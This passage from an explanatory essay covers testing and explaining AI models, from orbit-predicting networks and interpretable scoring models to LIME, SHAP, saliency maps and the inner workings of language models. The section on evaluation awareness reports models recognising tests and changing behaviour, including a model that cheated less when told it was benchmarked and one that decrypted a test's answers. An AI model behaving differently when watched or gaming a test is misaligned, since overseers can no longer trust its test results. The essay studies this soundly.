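where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something equivalent to this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to output forces instead of positions. Vafa and colleagues tried this with orbits from our own solar system and supplied 1 percent of the true forces as examples. The network's predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

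The researchers next trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of simulated galaxies. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance from the sun. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law for every sample.

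Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on 64 squares. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept just enough information for their original task.

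The orbit network may still contain some trace of Newton's law, since further training may have built a new shortcut and left useful knowledge unused. An astronomer who only needs positions in similar solar systems has little reason to care whether it does, because Kepler also predicted orbits very well without a theory of gravity. But someone who assumed from the near-perfect score that the network had learned physics could go wrong by using it to calculate forces.

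Testing also exposed the problem. Vafa and colleagues set the network a new task and examined its outputs, without needing to interpret its parameters. But they needed permission to train it further, which black-box access doesn't include.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an orbit predictor, a language model can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as their developers intend.

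*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models were given 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months.

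Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures don't show how often a model considers the possibility unprompted. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble what any one company's users do. The choice of records also affected the scores. All the models rated sessions from Claude models as more like real use than sessions from other models, and this kind of difference can change which model ranks highest.

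*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction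 and size of the effect, readers can't correct the audit results for it.

Two experiments in November 2026 tried to measure the effect, and their results point in different directions. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and these figures cover one environment, so peralice called the findings very tentative.

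*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, a model working on a long task came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

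The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it disclosed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. Either way, a test score can be too high or too low, and a tester who sees only the score can't tell which.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also invalidate a test of skill. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence of other abilities, but it doesn't measure how well the model searches.

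Evaluators have tried to make tests more realistic, but Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, and that a model's failure to mention a test is far from enough to rule out that it noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test.

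### What is left of the comparison with drugs

In a trial of a drug such as lithium, researchers hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because their expectations affect the results. The results can still mislead if the patients were unusual, but the drug can't detect the trial and act differently because of it. A language model can, so testers have to hide the test from the model itself, even though it processes everything they give it.

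The comparison works much better for simpler systems. The bank's loan formula gives the same output for the same application whether a tester or a real borrower submitted it, and a network that classifies photographs of the retina is just as consistent when given the same photograph. For these systems, the main worries are too few tests and tests that don't resemble real use.

London's proposals address much of both worries. He wanted regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks for which testing had shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would have to test it on data from varied settings and find where it becomes inaccurate. Before doctors used it routinely, a trial would compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and checks would continue afterwards. Under such rules, regulators could approve the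 orbit network for predicting positions but not for calculating forces.

Applying the same rules to a chatbot is harder, because its users bring it an almost unlimited range of tasks. Evaluation awareness makes it more important to check behaviour in real use, which the tests were supposed to predict. OpenAI has started to track the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they lack records of how people use the system. Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened, which may be tolerable when a chatbot gets a train time wrong but not when it helps someone make a nerve agent.

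## How a model works: readable models and added explanations

A developer has two ways to explain how a model that scores or classifies works. The first is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. The second is to keep a complicated model and use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of its outputs. An interpretable model may predict less accurately, and a post hoc explanation may be wrong about the model.

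### Points, rules and curves

The simplest interpretable models are points systems, which doctors have long written by hand. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm learned from data, which estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and an estimated risk of 73.1 percent. A 45-year-old with no record has minus one point and an estimated risk of 11.9 percent.

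A rule list is a series of if-then statements. One of Rudin's predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. The program that found them, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

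share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error. Older programs added conditions one at a time and could end up with 200 where five would have done. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of the possible lists, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

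Additive models allow more detail:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds to the score at each of its values. The bank's loan formula is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, so forty years in one job can cancel out five missed payments. If the line for years in a job could bend, the benefit could level off after a few years, and the bank could see this on a chart. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and people can view these terms as heat maps.

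### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula the bank uses. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

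A less accurate model, made of readable rules, then turned up the odd finding that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

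A held-out test couldn't reveal this fault, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. The asthma rule was correct about who had died in the records and wrong only for its intended use, deciding who needed a hospital bed.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

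Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs per patient. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.849 and 0.846 of two black boxes that combine many decision trees. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a second task, it practically tied with the better black box. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could delete that term or redraw it. The charts also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The chart for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

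Asthma was an easy case because everyone involved knew it is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Someone reading the charts could still overlook a false pattern that sounds plausible, or delete a true one that seems surprising.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her main objection is that the explanations aren't completely faithful to the black box. One that matched it in every case would be the same function, so nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in 10% of them, a user can't tell whether the current case is one of those.

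An explanation can also match the outputs and still give the wrong cause. As in the dispute over COMPAS, a simpler model fitted to the scores may show race as the cause when the scores came from age and criminal record. A court might then read that the program gave a defendant a high score because he was black, even if it never used race. Rudin would rather call such accounts "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

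An explanation of one decision can be true without reproducing the whole model, so the argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply to every explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, it can check this by running the model again with the lower figure. Rudin raises two fair objections to such explanations, though neither makes the bank's statement false. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and these statements don't help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database.

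Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits the claim mostly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of loan records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions about it, which significantly improved the predictions.

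She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company will struggle to charge for a formula anyone can copy. She therefore suggests that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This seems better, because it would give a court or hospital the accuracy figure it needs without assuming the result in advance.

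### What readability costs in accuracy

London argues that a readable model harms patients if it misses more disease, so the size of any loss in accuracy matters. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model trained on the same data. In 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black box would rank the positive case higher in about 17 more pairs than the additive model would. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

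A model that is too simple can perform much worse than a black box. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. XGBoost, a popular black box made of decision trees, did best on six. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost on one dataset, but on another it scored 0.358 to XGBoost's 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that same dataset. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost or beat it on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the seventh.

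These results fit Rudin's 2018 complaint that people "prove" the trade-off by comparing the latest black box with an interpretable method from 1984. Developers now have much better options. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small trees, and symbolic regression usually ranked highest for predicting quantities. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. The study ranks only interpretable methods, so it helps developers choose among them but doesn't settle how far they trail black boxes.

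Some accurate additive models are called readable but may not be. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that their pair terms often have such irregular contours and sudden jumps that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. Koike restricted each pair term to the shape of a simple lopsided hill. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

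So Rudin is mostly right about tables like the bank's, where a well-chosen interpretable model usually loses little accuracy. But a hospital that screens a million people might reasonably refuse to accept even a small loss. Her case is weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself. She thinks some interpretability is possible there too, but accepts that it is harder to define.

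### How LIME explains one prediction

Anyone who does use a black box needs another way to find out what it did. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that even a very curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. To explain a single output, LIME works as follows:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
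2. Make thousands of copies with random parts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula, limited to a few parts, that predicts the recorded outputs.
6. Present the formula's weights as the explanation.

In step 5, the method minimises the sum over all copies z of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

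where f is the black box, g is the simple formula and π(z) is the weight from step 4. Squaring the difference penalises large errors, and the weight makes errors on close copies count most. The whole procedure needs only black-box access.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On religious texts from elsewhere, the program was right only 57.3 percent of the time. A version trained without many of the spurious words was right on 69 percent of those texts but scored 88.6 percent on the original test, so choosing by the original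 test score would have favored the program that did worse on new texts.

Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

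LIME has weaknesses that follow from its design. It generates the copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations, and the user has to decide how quickly the weights shrink with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several such sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that removing patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the remaining patches are still sepia.

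### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides an output among the inputs. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a way to share out what a group of players earned together. Suppose a bank's model gives these approval scores to an applicant with a good income and little debt:

| What the model has to go on | Approval score |
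|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 0.2 |
| Income alone | 0.5 |
| Debt alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Income adds 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and 0.6 if it comes after debt (from 0.3 to 0.9). Income's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.45. Debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after income, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

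With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. For input i among n inputs, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only those inputs. The last bracket is the change in the score when input i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is one half for both possible sets, as in the example.

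Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the model's output. A missing input has a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before in every combination of inputs, the contribution assigned to that input does not fall.

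In practice, v(S) is hard to compute because most models can't run with an input missing. SHAP fills in the missing inputs from other people's data and averages the results. The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so it may combine one applicant's very low income with another's very large mortgage and score an implausible borrower. The number of sets also doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

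A Shapley value can hide how inputs work together. In the example, income alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 of the rise appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An applicant who reads "income: 0.45" can't tell that a third of it depends on having little debt.

### How explanations exposed faulty X-ray models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such systems relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. If most positive images come from one group of hospitals and most negative ones from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital.

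The team used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, according to the University of Washington's computer science department, the Allen School (2021). Physics World reports that DeGrave and Janizek also used a program to transform the images and edited some by hand. Editing tests the explanation, because if a network relies on a marker, changing the marker should change the diagnosis.

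Testing at another hospital had revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data isn't enough to prove that a system relies on real signs of disease, since the new data may contain the same shortcuts. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained networks to detect particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't trained to detect.

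### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all at once, and drew the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the original had learned. A second check compares the network's map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) also describes this check.

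Some methods fail because they mostly trace the outlines of objects, as an edge-detecting filter would. The outline of a dog still looks like a sensible reason to answer "dog". Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute.

Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, since a method that coloured pixels at random would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model really uses, which the test alone cannot show.

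### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one that treated a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another that treated it as a reason against.

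The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Two other methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also asked people how they resolved such conflicts. In 86 percent of the responses, people described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or admitted to having no idea.

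Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Suppose an applicant has missed no payments and the average applicant has missed 0.5. A method that measures slope gives +0.8 for missed payments in the bank's formula, because another missed payment would raise z by 0.8. SHAP gives 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.4, because this applicant's clean record lowered z compared with the average. Both are correct, but someone who reads each number as "the effect of missed payments" will think one must be wrong.

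Explanations can also be wrong because developers make mistakes or manipulate them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes how reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation. The mistake was found during development, but a bank that saw only the finished explanations could easily have missed it. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that dishonest developers can manipulate LIME and SHAP. The artificial inputs these methods create often look unlike real applications, so a developer can build a model that detects them and scores them without bias, while still scoring real applications with bias.

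### What SHAP can't tell a refused applicant

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can be no better than guessing for working this out. Their result also covers Integrated Gradients, another popular method, and every other method that treats inputs separately when the model does and whose contributions add up to the difference between the output and an average or other baseline.

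Suppose a model uses only income and gives one applicant a score of 0.6, when the average score is 0.4. SHAP must assign income a contribution of +0.2, because the contributions have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. This is true whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's level. Either is possible with the same average, as long as scores at other income levels make up the difference.

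Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, always contains such pairs. In the worst case, a rule that uses SHAP to identify 70 percent of the models in which more income helps will also wrongly identify at least 70 percent of the models in which it doesn't. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear formula like the bank's, for which these methods give the right direction once the user takes the average into account.

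Real networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to determine which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

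SHAP can still be useful for other purposes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turned explanations into predictors and found that these predictors came close to the black box's accuracy, which suggests that the explanations capture much of its overall behaviour. The applicant's question needs a different approach, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the input changed. For example, a bank could raise the income entered for the applicant in steps of $1,000 and record each new score. This requires only black-box access, but someone has to choose realistic changes and decide which inputs to change together.

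### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help its reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula with either two or eight inputs, and some participants could read its weights while others saw only its prediction. The predictions for typical apartments were the same for everyone.

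People who could read the two-input formula were better at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely to follow them, although on typical apartments most would have done better by copying the model's answer. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who saw a black box.

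The researchers suspected information overload. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not estate agents. But the weights they saw were the model itself, so the result is a problem for Rudin's case for readable models as well as for LIME and SHAP.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a randomised trial published in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of respiratory failure. They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time. Each then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and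 from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the areas that the model had used. Accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the researchers had made the faults as obvious as they could. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have. The trial was a web survey, and its participants were younger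 than average, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently.

Later studies haven't overturned this finding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions and to 88.5 percent when they also saw saliency maps, but the further gain wasn't statistically significant. In another, explanations showing how an image would have to differ to change the diagnosis did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the 118 participants weren't experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations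 improved accuracy, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it didn't test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule under much easier conditions. They had the rule written out in words, they had time to discuss it with doctors, and no patient was waiting for a decision. Jabbour's clinicians had to interpret a heatmap while diagnosing a patient. She recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before anyone deploys a model, which is also when they have the best chance of finding it with a readable rule or a saliency map.

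## How a model works: looking inside large language models

Suppose the bank has a large language model read each applicant's file and write a recommendation. Nobody knows how to build a points system or rule list that could do this. LIME could still delete words from the file to find which ones make a refusal more likely. But a file may contain thousands of words, and deleting one can change the meaning of its neighbours. The recommendation is also a text in which every word depends on the ones before it. The model may infer something that appears in neither the file nor the recommendation, such as that the applicant is about to retire, and a ranking of input words can't reveal that. Researchers therefore read the reasoning that a model writes out, or study the numbers it computes while it works.

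### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. People can read it without technical skill, and they might mistake it for a complete explanation. The model produces this text as it does any other, one likely word after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the real ones.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint caused the answer, and faithful reasoning would mention it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used planted cues and found that models can systematically give other reasons instead. Hints are a narrow test, though. In 2026, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts reported that a training method raised scores by 35 points in tests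 with hints but by only 2 on a more general set of questions.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can be trained to explain themselves better. The researchers trained models on thousands of measured examples of how editing a prompt had changed their own behaviour, and the models became much better at predicting the effect of new edits. However, a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The study therefore found no evidence that a model can draw on private knowledge of its own workings. This comparison covered only two small models, and earlier studies disagree. Training models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were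 often wrong.

Written reasoning is still useful to an examiner. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, the examiner knows what to check. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

To study how a model works inside, an examiner needs its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Unlike the model's parameters, these change from one text to the next. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers and passes this list through many layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the list, multiplies its own fixed list by that number, and adds the result to the first list.

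An examiner cannot tell which concepts a model is using just by looking up which neurons are active, because some neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Researchers found one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

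A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + ...

Here b is a constant list, each d is a fixed list that belongs to one feature, and each a is a number, zero or higher, for how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ...)

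The first part rewards accuracy. The second penalizes every active feature, so most of the a's are zero and only a few features describe any one word. Researchers then collect the texts in which a feature is strongest and usually have a language model write a label for it, such as "AI regulation".

An examiner who reads these labels relies on two approximations. The reconstruction loses some of the original activations, and the label is a guess based on examples.

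### Single neurons may be readable after all

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the reason for building sparse autoencoders. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure.

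Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs have one job that spread to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think them unrelated. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count, and on what counts as one job.

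His colleagues tested the idea on another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A judge given the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the alternative was random text. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

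*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, supports Cammarata using a different method. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

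This makes the parts of a model easier to read, but a model has a great many of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. All these results come from open models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

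### Tracing a computation

A list of active concepts doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Attribution methods try to measure this with slopes. If the bank's language model must answer "yes" or "no", an examiner can take

Δ = (model's score for "yes") − (model's score for "no")

and calculate how fast Δ would change if the numbers representing each input word changed slightly. A steep slope suggests that the word matters. The calculation runs backward through the whole network, so it requires the parameters. Relevance patching is a refined version that changes how the backward calculation passes through certain steps.

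Circuit tracing extends this to the inside of the model by estimating how strongly each feature in one layer influences features in later layers. Researchers then draw a map of the strongest paths from the prompt to the answer. The 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that reading such a map took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the tools could introduce artefacts that didn't reflect the underlying model. However, the maps may not need sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

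### Turning activations into words

Other tools translate activations into language. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally produces the next word. The result is a list of words that the model seems to be predicting at that point.

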